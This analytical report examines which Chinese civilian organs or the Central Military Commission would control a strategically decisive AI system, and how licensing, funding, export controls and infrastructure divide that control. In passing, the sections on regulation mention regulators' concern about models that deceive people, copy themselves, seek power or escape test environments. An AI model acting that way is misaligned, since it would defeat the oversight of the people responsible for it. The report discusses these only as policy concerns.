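# Civilian Party-state organs and the Central Military Commission: who would hold China's most powerful AI

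## China's Party, government and army, and what it means to hold an AI system

Companies build China's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Civilian agencies regulate those companies, plan the sector and fund part of its research, and committees of senior Communist Party leaders direct the agencies. The armed forces are outside this arrangement and take their orders from the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs. If a Chinese developer produced a system powerful enough to settle a contest between China and another state, it is not obvious which of these would end up holding it. That depends partly on how the Party, the government and the army relate to one another, and partly on what it means to "have" an AI system.

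### The Party, the State Council and the army

The Party ranks above both the government and the army. Its Central Committee has 205 full members and meets only occasionally. Between meetings, a Politburo of around two dozen leaders carries out the committee's functions, and its seven-member Standing Committee makes the highest decisions, according to Outlook India's *China's Politburo Explained*. Xi leads all three bodies as the Party's general secretary.

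The government in the narrow sense is the State Council, China's cabinet, led by Premier Li Qiang. It includes the ministries and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body. The State Council formally answers to the legislature, the National People's Congress, but the analyst Matt Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that real political power lies with the Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside the state bodies.

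In Li Lecheng's recent career, the Party post has twice changed hands before the state post. He became Party secretary of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) in February 2025 and its minister in April. On 23 September 2026 the state news agency Xinhua announced that the Party's Central Committee had recently made him Party secretary of Anhui province, according to *李乐成任安徽省委书记（图/简历）* (2026) from Phoenix (凤凰网). He legally remained minister for another six weeks. The legislature voted to remove him on 6 November, and Xi, signing as president of the state, issued the order, which China.com.cn (中国网) published as *中华人民共和国主席令（第九十一号）* (2026).

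The army fits this pattern only in part. The CMC commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which serves the Party. The state constitution gives the CMC its own section, separate from the State Council's, and the CMC's chairman answers to the legislature, not the premier. The two bodies therefore have equal rank, and the State Council has no authority to give the CMC orders. The Ministry of National Defence is part of the State Council but commands no troops.

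The CMC is one organ with two names. It is the Central Military Commission of the Party and, since the 1982 constitution, the Central Military Commission of the People's Republic. The Central Committee decides who sits on the Party commission, and the legislature gives the same people the state title.

An ordinary Party committee is supposed to settle important matters collectively, by discussion and a vote, but the CMC's chairman has the final say on military matters. This "chairman responsibility system" is in both the state constitution and the Party charter. Other members can advise him, prepare proposals and carry out decisions, but a majority of them cannot bind him. The premier has a comparable position in the State Council, whose work he directs under a "premier responsibility system". However, the premier, Li Qiang, ranks below the Party's general secretary, who is also the CMC's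 chairman.

At present the rule has little to override, because Xi's purge of the high command has reduced the commission from seven members to two, himself and the vice chairman, General Zhang Shengmin (Mint, *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*). On 29 October 2026 the Central Committee elected Zhang to the Politburo, which had no PLA representative until then (NPR, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, 2026).

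All the lines of authority thus lead to Xi, who is general secretary, president and chairman of the CMC. He outranks every ministry and every general, but it is unclear which organisation would act for him. That depends on whose engineers would run the system, whose computers it would run on, and which chain of command his instructions would pass through.

### How a Party commission directs a ministry

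On the civilian side, that chain often runs through a Party central commission, a committee of senior leaders that directs one policy field across several ministries. Its members have other full-time jobs and meet only occasionally, so the commission's office does the continuous work. It prepares papers for the meetings, gathers the ministries' views, passes down the leaders' decisions and follows up on them. Very often the office is itself a ministry or agency. A minister who runs such an office can make requests of other ministries in the name of the Politburo member who chairs the commission, and these carry more weight than requests from an equal.

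The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the clearest case of an organ that belongs to both Party and state. It regulates online content, data and AI services, and it doubles as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi used to chair that commission, and Sheehan says the chairman is now Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. On the state side, the State Council appointed Zhang Yongjun as a deputy director of the CAC in September 2026, replacing Niu Yibing (Xinhua, *China's State Council appoints, removes officials*, 2026). The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, heads both the Party office and the state agency, and is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

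That last post helps to explain how a regulator of online speech came to regulate AI. In *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an essay on governing the online environment for the Party journal *Qiushi*, Zhuang (庄荣文, 2026) wrote that his agency's work has expanded from information to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents. He also conceded that the harder problems usually involve several departments, and called for them to share information, assess cases jointly and enforce the rules together. This suggests that his agency cannot simply command the others.

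The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) took on a similar double role in 2023, when the Party revived its Central Science and Technology Commission and put the commission's office in the ministry. Sheehan describes this as a shift from a mainly state organisation towards a Party-facing one. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and Politburo Standing Committee member, became chairman of the commission, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, became director of its office.

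The NDRC's authority over AI is less clear. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, but never announced this. Sheehan has heard, but could not confirm, that one of the NDRC's vice chairs leads a working group for the purpose. Outsiders can see that the NDRC has been the second signatory on key AI regulations since mid-2023, and that it leads the State Council's "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Ding's State Council portfolio includes the NDRC. He Lifeng, a vice premier who used to run the NDRC and now runs the office of the Party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, also has influence over it, though less directly. Sheehan says he does not know how these ties combine in practice, and he warns that outsiders' accounts of who controls what are partly informed speculation.

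The bodies compare as follows. The date after each name is the latest on which a public record shows that person in the post.

| Body | Type | Superior | Head | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Party office and state agency in one | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Zhuang Rongwen (1 December 2026) | Writes and enforces the binding rules on AI services |
| NDRC | Planning commission of ministerial rank | State Council | Zheng Shanjie (6 November 2026) | Coordinates AI policy and plans computing infrastructure |
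| MIIT | Ministry | State Council | Post apparently vacant (27 November 2026) | Promotes industrial uses of AI and sets technical standards |
| MOST | Ministry and office of a Party commission | State Council and Central Science and Technology Commission | Yin Hejun (29 September 2026) | Advises the leadership on science and funds major projects |
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Party central commission | Party leadership | Cai Qi (mid-2026) | Directs policy on the internet and data |
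| Central Science and Technology Commission | Party central commission | Party leadership | Ding Xuexiang (mid-2026) | Directs national science strategy |
| Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission | Party central commission | Party leadership | Xi Jinping (mid-2026) | Directs economic policy, including the NDRC's field |
| CMC | Party organ and state organ with the same members | Party Central Committee and, on paper, the legislature | Xi Jinping (29 October 2026) | Commands the PLA |

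The roles and the names of the three Party commissions' chairmen come from Sheehan. The Insider's *Власти Китая признали слабый спрос ключевой проблемой экономики страны* reports that Zheng met business leaders in November as head of the NDRC. Yin spoke as science minister at the press conference covered in Xinhua's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development* (2026).

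MIIT is the only uncertain entry, because the order that removed Li Lecheng named no successor. Three weeks later, a vice minister, Ke Jixin, chaired a ministry session for officials on Party discipline, according to the ministry's notice (工业和信息化部, 2026). Officials from the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence also attended. That agency supervises the arms industry and is part of MIIT, so civilian organs and military business are less separate than they look in a table.

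Still, civilians have represented China on AI abroad. The Chinese side at the 2024 government talks with the United States consisted of the foreign ministry, MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Party's foreign affairs commission, with no military body. This is weak evidence about who would control a powerful system, since foreign ministries usually lead talks of this kind. It does show that the agencies with a public role in AI policy are outside the military chain of command.

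### Strategically decisive AI

In this report, an AI system counts as strategically decisive if it would give its holder an advantage large enough to settle a contest between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a stronger version, a lead sufficient for world domination. A system might meet the weaker standard if it could disable an opponent's command networks at the start of a war, or if it could do AI research so much faster than people that its owner's lead kept growing.

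People disagree about whether any such system will exist. Those who expect one argue that every other kind of power draws on intelligence, so a large lead in it would soon become a lead in weapons, intelligence-gathering and production. Sceptics doubt that this would happen so quickly. Factories, power stations and armies change slowly whatever the software can do, and *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the pace at which organisations adopt AI will limit its effects. A rival a few months behind may also catch up before the leader can exploit its advantage. And a state with nuclear missiles on submarines can still retaliate unless the new system can find the submarines or stop the missiles.

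Xi and his colleagues would face the question of who would hold such a system as soon as they believed a particular system was decisive, even if they were mistaken and the dispute was still unresolved. The way China handles its present models is therefore imperfect evidence of what they would decide, because it handles them as commercial products.

### Five powers that make up "holding"

Control of an AI system is easier to divide than control of a missile, which the unit that keeps it can guard and, with the right codes, fire. Holding an AI system means having one or more of five powers over it.

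The power to license, which in China belongs mainly to the CAC, lets a regulator permit or forbid a model's release. A regulator can use this veto to keep a model from the public even if it can't make the model do anything. Whoever pays for research and computers influences what a developer tries to build, but this influence tends to weaken once the system is finished and the money is spent.

Possessing an AI system means having its weights and the computers to run them. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Operating the system means having the staff who keep it working, connect it to other equipment and repair it when it fails. Controlling its use means having the power to decide which tasks it performs and against whom.

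Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model and the CAC clears it for release. A state-owned telecommunications firm runs the model in its own data centre, and a provincial police bureau uses it to search case files. Control of the model is then divided among all four. The CAC can order the public version off the market, the company has the original weights and the engineers who understand them, and the telecommunications firm can switch off the machines. The police bureau has none of these powers, but it alone decides what the model looks for. If a PLA unit took the police bureau's place, the CAC's position would be weaker still, because China's general rules on data do not cover the army.

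These powers can also become split among different bodies over time. A ministry might fund a system that a company then possesses, and the CMC might later claim the right to decide its use while company engineers kept operating it because no one else could. One observer could then truthfully report that the military controlled the system, and another that the company did. For a strategically decisive system, the powers to possess, operate and decide use would matter most, since a licence to sell to the public means little if the owner never intends to sell the system.

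### Where Chinese models stand in late 2026

China's frontier AI, meaning its most capable general-purpose models, comes from a handful of companies, including young firms such as Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek and large established ones such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Their best published models are strong but trail the American leaders. In September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5, from the American developer Anthropic, a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index, in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro in the same month and cited 45 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The gap is about 12 points on Xiaomi's own figure. Index points do not convert neatly into months of lag, and the Chinese scores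 cover only models whose developers have published the weights, so a company may have something better in-house.

Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, online for anyone to download. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, published in the state newspaper *Global Times*, Chen and Gu (2026) presented the release as a national achievement and called Kimi K3 the world's largest open-source model by parameter count. Size is a poor guide to ability, as Kimi K3's place behind two Chinese rivals on Xiaomi's list shows, but it affects who can use the model. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, so an operator would need 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load them. A ministry, an army research institute or a foreign company can meet that requirement, but most individuals cannot.

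Once a model's weights are published, no one holds it exclusively, so neither the CMC nor the Pentagon has to seize Kimi K3. This suggests that neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government regards the model as decisive, since neither would knowingly give a rival the means to win a contest. Chinese officials may also restrict publication. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed regulating AI technologies, alongside measures on goods from tunnel-boring machines to drones that ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* interprets as a search for leverage over other countries. Even if officials stop a company from publishing its next model, they cannot recall weights that people abroad have already copied.

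### Four positions

Four views compete on who would hold a strategically decisive system.

- The civilian organs would hold it, because they already license, plan and help to pay for the industry that would produce it.
- The CMC would hold it, because a system able to settle a contest between states is in effect a weapon, and in China the CMC commands the forces that use weapons.
- Xi and the Party centre would hold it directly, because they would trust neither the ministries nor the generals with something so powerful.
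- No organ would hold it, at least at first, because the weights, the computers and the people able to run them would still be inside a company.

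## The case for the civilian organs: they decide which models may be released

A company needs the CAC's approval to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and people who expect the civilian organs to hold a decisive system base their argument on this veto. Training a large model is so expensive that a developer needs customers, so it has to stay on good terms with the agency that admits it to the market. To get approval, it must show officials how its model behaves and answer their questions about the training data. Civilian testers would therefore be among the first people in the state to find out if a model was far more capable than its rivals. They could forbid its release, and the company could then use its expensive system only on the regulator's terms. The PLA, like any other customer, would have to ask a civilian agency for access.

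Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) implies in its title that Chinese officials already have the means to hold back a domestic equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos model. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned that Mythos could endanger the country's critical information infrastructure, Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports.

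The argument fits public chatbots well but is much less convincing for a strategic system, because the CAC's main rules apply only to services offered to the public.

### How the CAC came to regulate AI

When China published its first national AI plan in 2017, MOST was the leading agency in AI policy and the CAC was marginal, according to a history by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. This changed after 2020. By then, recommendation algorithms on platforms such as Douyin and Weibo determined what hundreds of millions of people read and watched, and a personalised feed could push officially approved stories out of sight. The CAC responded with binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on deepfakes in January 2023.

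Some of these rules, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The rules still mattered later because they created a compulsory register of algorithms, and because the CAC's staff learned from dealing with AI companies what information to ask for and which changes were technically feasible.

The CAC then overreached with a draft rule on generative AI, published in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The draft required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars publicly proposed changes, companies including Baidu lobbied privately, and the final version in July was milder. Sheehan writes that the CAC also lost some of its authority over data to the National Data Administration, which was set up under the NDRC in 2023.

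The Carnegie Endowment sees a cycle in which China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and relax it when they feel behind. If this is right, a decisive Chinese system would favour the CAC, which gained most of its power during the last period of confidence. But there have been only a few such shifts since 2017, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks the pattern became harder to read in 2025, when AI companies were strong but the economy was weak.

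### How a chatbot reaches the public

The central rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in an unofficial English translation from AGORA. The CAC issued them with the NDRC, MIIT, MOST, the education and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator, and they took effect on 15 August 2023.

Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans, among other things, content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 7 requires them to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and get consent to use personal information unless the law provides otherwise.

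The April draft required every public service to undergo a security assessment before launch, but Article 17 of the final text requires this only of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress 2023 translation). A general chatbot can discuss politics with anyone who opens it, so it very likely falls into this category. The narrower wording mostly helps specialised tools. Article 17 also requires developers of covered services to file their algorithms under the 2022 rules, and the CAC has since built a separate filing procedure for generative AI services.

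The assessment consists largely of test questions. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee that works under the CAC, told companies how to prepare. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A separate bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In samples from this bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making its model avoid those subjects. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

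The developer then applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the national CAC completes the filing. Companies whose apps call an already filed model have a lighter duty, which is to register with the local office. Both must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

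"Filing" works more like a licence than a notification. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had an early version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, ready in March 2023 but gave access by invitation only. It opened the chatbot to everyone more than five months later, on 31 August, once it had official approval. The measures had taken effect about two weeks earlier.

Once the service is running, Article 12 requires the provider to label generated images and video. Rules that took effect in September 2025 require both a visible notice and a marker in the file's metadata. Article 14 requires the provider to stop any illegal content, correct the model (for instance, by further training) and report to the authorities. Under Article 19, inspectors can require the provider to explain its training data and algorithm and to give "necessary" technical and data support. Where other laws set no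 penalty, Article 21 lets regulators issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

The CAC uses these powers on a large scale. The first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million items of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree (植德). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and another 955 had registered, so most of the campaign's targets cannot have been on either list unless it counted products very differently. The agency can remove products in bulk, but thousands of them seem to have reached users without its permission.

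The number of filings has grown quickly. The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 446 for 2025. The latest total of 1,245 implies 497 in the first ten months of 2026. These figures count services, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) cautions that the number of models or companies is different. The CAC lists only the services that pass, so outsiders cannot tell how often it refuses one.

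### From political content to loss of control

For most of its time as an AI regulator, the CAC has tested for what it calls content security, which mainly means political risk. The 31 categories in the 2024 requirements reflect this: eight cover violations of socialist values, nine discrimination, five commercial misconduct, seven harm to other people's rights, and two inaccurate or unreliable answers. The document also urged providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these. A model could therefore have met every numerical requirement and still been very capable of hacking power grids.

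The agency's subordinate bodies have widened the scope over about two years. In September 2025 TC260 and CNCERT, the national centre that coordinates responses to cyber emergencies, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a catalogue of risks with recommended countermeasures. The risks include the use of models to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and the possibility that an advanced system could acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. Sheehan notes how much attention the framework gives to such extreme risks.

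The framework is not binding, but it can indirectly influence tests that are. TC260 is using the catalogue to plan new technical standards, many of them led by WG9, its new working group on AI safety and security. If the CAC then asks for evidence that a service meets a recommended standard, meeting it becomes a condition of entering the market. The 2024 question bank gained its force in much the same way. Tests for cyber misuse or loss of control could become mandatory this way without a new law.

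Officials have moved faster on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, Outlook India reports. It calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and says users should keep the final decision. China has also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. This would be stronger than most of TC260's output because companies would have to follow it whether or not a regulator asked about it.

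MIIT plays a larger part in this than its place among seven signatories suggests. Sheehan credits the ministry with much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules. MIIT's research academy, CAICT, and the industry standards bodies under the ministry write standards, test models and certify products. Other official testing is also growing. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that in July 2026 the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models that would address problems such as data leaks and false answers. The Ministry of State Security takes part in evaluations of cyber vulnerabilities.

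No single organ evaluates frontier risks, so the CAC would not necessarily be the first state body to recognise a decisive model, which weakens one step in the argument. If the model's main strength were hacking, the first officials to understand what it could do might well work for state security.

### Models that the public never uses

Under Article 2, the 2023 measures apply to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. A second provision, absent from the April draft, exempts companies, research institutions and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Han Kun Law Offices (2023) also reads the final text as excluding research and internal applications.

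A company can therefore train a model and use it to write software or design the next model without ever filing it. The training data rules in Article 7 apply to "providers", which Article 22 defines as those who use the technology to provide a generative AI service, so they do not cover a model's training until there is a service to regulate.

Military systems are outside the measures for a related reason. Article 2 covers only services offered to the public, so it does not cover a system used only by officers in a command post, even if a private company builds it under contract, as long as the company gives it to nobody else. The PLA therefore does not need an exemption, and the exemption in the measures names only civilian bodies, followed by "etc." The measures do not mention the PLA, and the departments that Article 16 makes responsible for supervision include no military body.

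The measures therefore miss the models most likely to be decisive. A developer would have strong reasons to keep a system private if it could win a war or speed up the developer's own research many times over. The developer could keep selling a weaker model with a valid filing number, and the officials who tested that model might learn nothing about the better one.

The penalties don't give the CAC possession of a model either. When a service is suspended, users lose access, but the weights stay on the company's computers. Article 19 comes closest to giving officials access to the model itself, since inspectors can demand technical assistance. However, it concerns inspections of generative AI services, and it requires inspectors to keep commercial secrets confidential. Of the five powers, the measures let the CAC license a system, but not possess it, operate it for the state's own purposes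 or decide its use.

The table sets out which rules apply to a model in different situations.

| Situation | 2023 measures | Other civilian rules |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot opens to the mainland public | Security assessment and filing | Labelling rules |
| An app calls a filed model | Registration with a local office | Labelling rules |
| A company keeps a model for research or internal use | Exempt | Ethics review in some cases, general laws on data and security |
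| A company supplies a model only to a PLA unit | Outside the scope | No CAC filing, and no CAC authority over the PLA |
| A company transfers control of a covered technology abroad | Not addressed | Registration before export, perhaps a licence later |

### Civilian rules that reach unreleased models

Export control is the clearest case of a civilian rule that can apply to a model before its release. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry and MOST published draft additions to China's list of controlled technologies, which would restrict some transfers of AI abroad. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including model weights and source code above certain thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. A model would qualify if it had at least 2 trillion parameters and was trained on "important data", or if it ranked among the world's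 top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Outsiders cannot easily rank a model they have never seen, so the number of parameters would probably matter most for a secret system.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters must already register transfers of the listed technologies, including those under way, even though the list is still a draft. A Chinese company must register if it sells or licenses the technology abroad, or if its technology comes under foreign ownership or control. The article describes the interim register as a way to collect information before officials decide what to license. Deploying a covered model overseas would also count as an export, but open-source technology already in the public domain would not be covered.

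These rules support the case for civilian organs in general more than the case for the CAC, because the commerce ministry and MOST wrote them. They also apply only when something crosses a border. If a company keeps its model in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, an export rule can prevent a foreigner from buying it, but doesn't determine which Chinese organ may use it.

Ethics review reaches further into research. Sheehan writes that MOST first promoted compulsory reviews for sensitive fields, including AI, and that MIIT took the lead when a final regulation required them in 2025. Under China's 2023 general rules on ethics in science, a committee at the institution doing the research carries out the review, and outside experts re-examine certain high-risk projects. The committee can delay or reject a project, but most of its members may work for the company whose project they are judging,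 and approval does not give the state any control over the finished model.

A general AI law could close more of the gap, but China does not yet have one. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes an article on AI for the first time. The article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it creates no duty to submit unreleased models for approval. In July, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi promised faster work on an AI law, according to *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), an IT之家 report carried by Sina. On 4 November, the day after another NDRC press conference, Caixin's Qin Jianhang (覃建行, 2026) reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* that work on comprehensive legislation would speed up but that no national AI statute existed.

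A domestic AI law does not appear to be imminent. Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) lists bills before senior legislators on 4 November, including one to ratify an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but the list has no domestic AI law. China is also preparing safety standards that would run from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news digest that draws on Bloomberg. The digest gives no timetable and does not show whether a developer would need approval before training a model or using it internally.

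### Whether the CAC could extend its remit

Defenders of the civilian view can reply that the exemption is only a line in a ministerial rule. Seven agencies wrote it in 2023, when China was trying to catch up, and they could delete it if the leadership became worried about companies' unreleased models.

The CAC's record of taking on new fields gives this reply some support. In September 2026 the agency announced filings for AI services that run on Honor and Xiaomi phones and for one from the developer StepFun, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reports. Separate rules on services that imitate human companionship came into force in July, and by the end of October one such service had filed.

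Senior officials have also become more concerned about risks that arise before release. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape the closed environments in which developers test them and attack real systems. A model can do that before it is released, so a regulator worried about this danger has a reason to inspect models earlier. Xi gave such a regulator political backing in a July speech, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. CNCERT already does similar work for cyberattacks.

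Still, the CAC's recent extensions to phones and companion services concern products that people use. Inspecting a company's unreleased research would be a different kind of power, and other civilian bodies would want a say in it. The NDRC is the body that speaks publicly about the planned AI law. The National Data Administration published its own draft in November on using data to train and run models, which etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) summarises. The draft would let a company that had followed the law and taken reasonable precautions cite this as grounds for reduced liability.

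The state can also control people who work on unreleased systems without going through the CAC. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, provincial authorities in Zhejiang reportedly began screening its potential investors, and some employees gave up their passports because they had access to possible state secrets. The Carnegie Endowment, which collected these reports, does not attribute either measure to the CAC.

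The rules could be extended to companies' internal models if the leadership wanted this and the other agencies agreed. Extending them to the PLA would also require the CMC's agreement, because it makes its own regulations for the armed forces. Civilian and military organs sometimes legislate together. In 2023, the State Council and the CMC jointly issued regulations on drone flights, which affect civilian and military users of the same airspace. A similar rule for AI could give civilian testers a role in approving military systems, if the CMC agreed.

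## The case for the civilian organs: they pay for and supply frontier AI

The second argument for the civilian view is that civilian bodies have a say in how Chinese companies get the chips, electricity, data and large sums of money needed to train a frontier model. These bodies therefore help decide which companies can build one, and have influence over them long before a regulator sees a finished product. Even a company that stays outside the CAC's filing system by keeping its model private needs these inputs.

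The argument is stronger for chips and electricity than for money, because a model needs chips and electricity as long as it runs. Since 2025 civilian agencies have restricted AI companies' access to foreign chips and American capital and cancelled the sale of one company to a foreign buyer. However, companies appear to pay for most frontier AI themselves, and no civilian agency is known to have used its control of supplies to take a model from its developer.

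### How the NDRC came to coordinate AI policy

The NDRC's early work on AI was mainly about infrastructure. Its "Eastern Data, Western Compute" project, launched in 2022, encourages companies to put data centres inland, where land and electricity are cheaper than near the coastal cities the centres serve.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) a larger role. Sheehan writes that the gap with the United States alarmed China's leaders, who had just spent two years disciplining their technology companies, and led them to reconsider how to balance control against growth. The NDRC was a natural choice of coordinator because its main job is economic planning and it has considerable power over funding.

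The leaders never published the mandate, so outsiders have to infer its scope from the tasks the NDRC has received. One is the AI Plus plan. Another seems to be overseeing the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of existing institutions that China launched in 2025 after other countries set up AI safety institutes. Sheehan heard that several parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of the association and that it ended up under the NDRC.

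The NDRC may have little power even as a coordinator, because it has the same rank as the ministries. If MIIT rejects one of its proposals, the dispute probably goes up to a vice premier or the premier. Sheehan says it is unclear how well the coordination works.

AI Plus, which the State Council published in August 2025, sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-enabled devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet these adoption targets with models well behind the frontier.

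The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy until 2030, has a similar emphasis. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert commentaries, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in its predecessor. Yet Johanna Costigan notes that the plan comes closest to artificial general intelligence in a line encouraging people to explore paths towards "general-purpose AI". The plan also raises the possibility of ultra-large computing clusters, which a frontier project would need. But civilian planners are mostly spreading resources across industry, science and public services. If they were preparing to hold a decisive system, they would be more likely to concentrate them on one or two developers.

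In October 2026 the Party and the State Council jointly issued guidelines on "new productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on research and industrial upgrading. According to The Standard, they promised more computing power and data and a full rollout of AI Plus, but warned officials against "blind investment" and "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech sectors. Officials whose investments cause major losses are supposed to answer for them. If the leadership enforces this, mayors will have less freedom to back a local AI company, and central planners will have more influence over which companies get support. But the State Council's planners do not set these priorities alone, because the Party also issued the guidelines.

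### Computers, electricity and data

Much of the planners' influence over computing depends on the National Unified Computing Power Network, which is meant to pool capacity across the country and send work to data centres with spare machines. Kendra Schaefer, writing in the DigiChina collection, attributes the project to American export controls. China can do little to speed up the development of better chips, so officials are trying to get more out of the ones it has. The five-year plan also calls for central coordination of new data centres, after local governments built many without enough electricity or demand. Schaefer sees this as a way for central planners to regain authority over where capacity goes.

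Part of the network already works. According to Global Times, a national platform monitors and coordinates computing power, lists more than 2,000 computing products and connects to more than 300 large models. The city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia has taken on 75,000 petaflops of work from Beijing, including model training for ByteDance, DeepSeek and Baidu. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second, and Nvidia's H200 chip performs about one petaflop at a precision common in training. If the official figure is for the same precision, that work would fill roughly 75,000 H200s.

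Three leading developers rely on a site that grew under a civilian plan. Officials who can see which data centres have spare capacity would also know where to find machines in an emergency, although planning a data centre does not give them possession of it.

Subsidies give civilian bodies a gentler kind of influence. Charles Sun writes in the same collection that some data centres using Chinese-made AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. The finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% advantage when the government compares bids. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before officials had finished the five-year plan, because a company now effectively needs to support domestic hardware to win large public contracts. Sun concludes that the state makes its preferred choice the cheapest rather than telling firms which models to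 build or which chips to adopt. These incentives can determine what hardware a model runs on, but they don't give any ministry control over the model.

One part of the plan would even increase the state's dependence on companies, by encouraging organisations to move their work to public cloud services such as Alibaba's and Huawei's. About 28% of potential users in China have done so, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, according to Schaefer. Government agencies and state-owned companies have generally preferred their own computers, but if they follow the plan, more of the state's work will run on machines that technology companies own.

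The state has chosen to own more of the data sector itself. In October 2026 it opened the China National Data Group, bringing the number of companies directly under the central government to 100. The State Council approved the group, and the agency that manages central state-owned companies acts as its shareholder. The group is to develop data resources and connect the infrastructure that carries them. Ding Xuexiang attended the opening, linked the group to China's opportunities in AI, and told government departments and local authorities to support it.

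The group could become important if developers run short of good public text and need records from factories, hospitals and government offices. A civilian company that controlled access to those records could favour some developers over others. The group has no track record yet, and its announced tasks do not include training a frontier model.

### Public money and company money

MOST influences AI largely by funding major research projects. In the 2023 reform, Sheehan writes, the leadership told it to concentrate on scientific strategy, including how to replace technologies that China can get only from abroad. The agriculture ministry took over its work on farming technology, and MIIT took over policy on high-tech industries and science parks. Specialised agencies supervised by MOST now review and manage individual research projects in its place. MOST can still influence which problems receive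 money, but it deals less directly with the laboratories that spend it. It also serves as the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, which may make up for some of this loss.

MIIT gained industrial responsibilities just before AI became a priority. *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* (Johnson, 2025) describes a June 2025 meeting where the ministry's leaders turned Xi's instructions on AI into a work programme. They planned to expand computing power, coordinate general and industry-specific models, build industrial datasets and steer capital towards AI companies.

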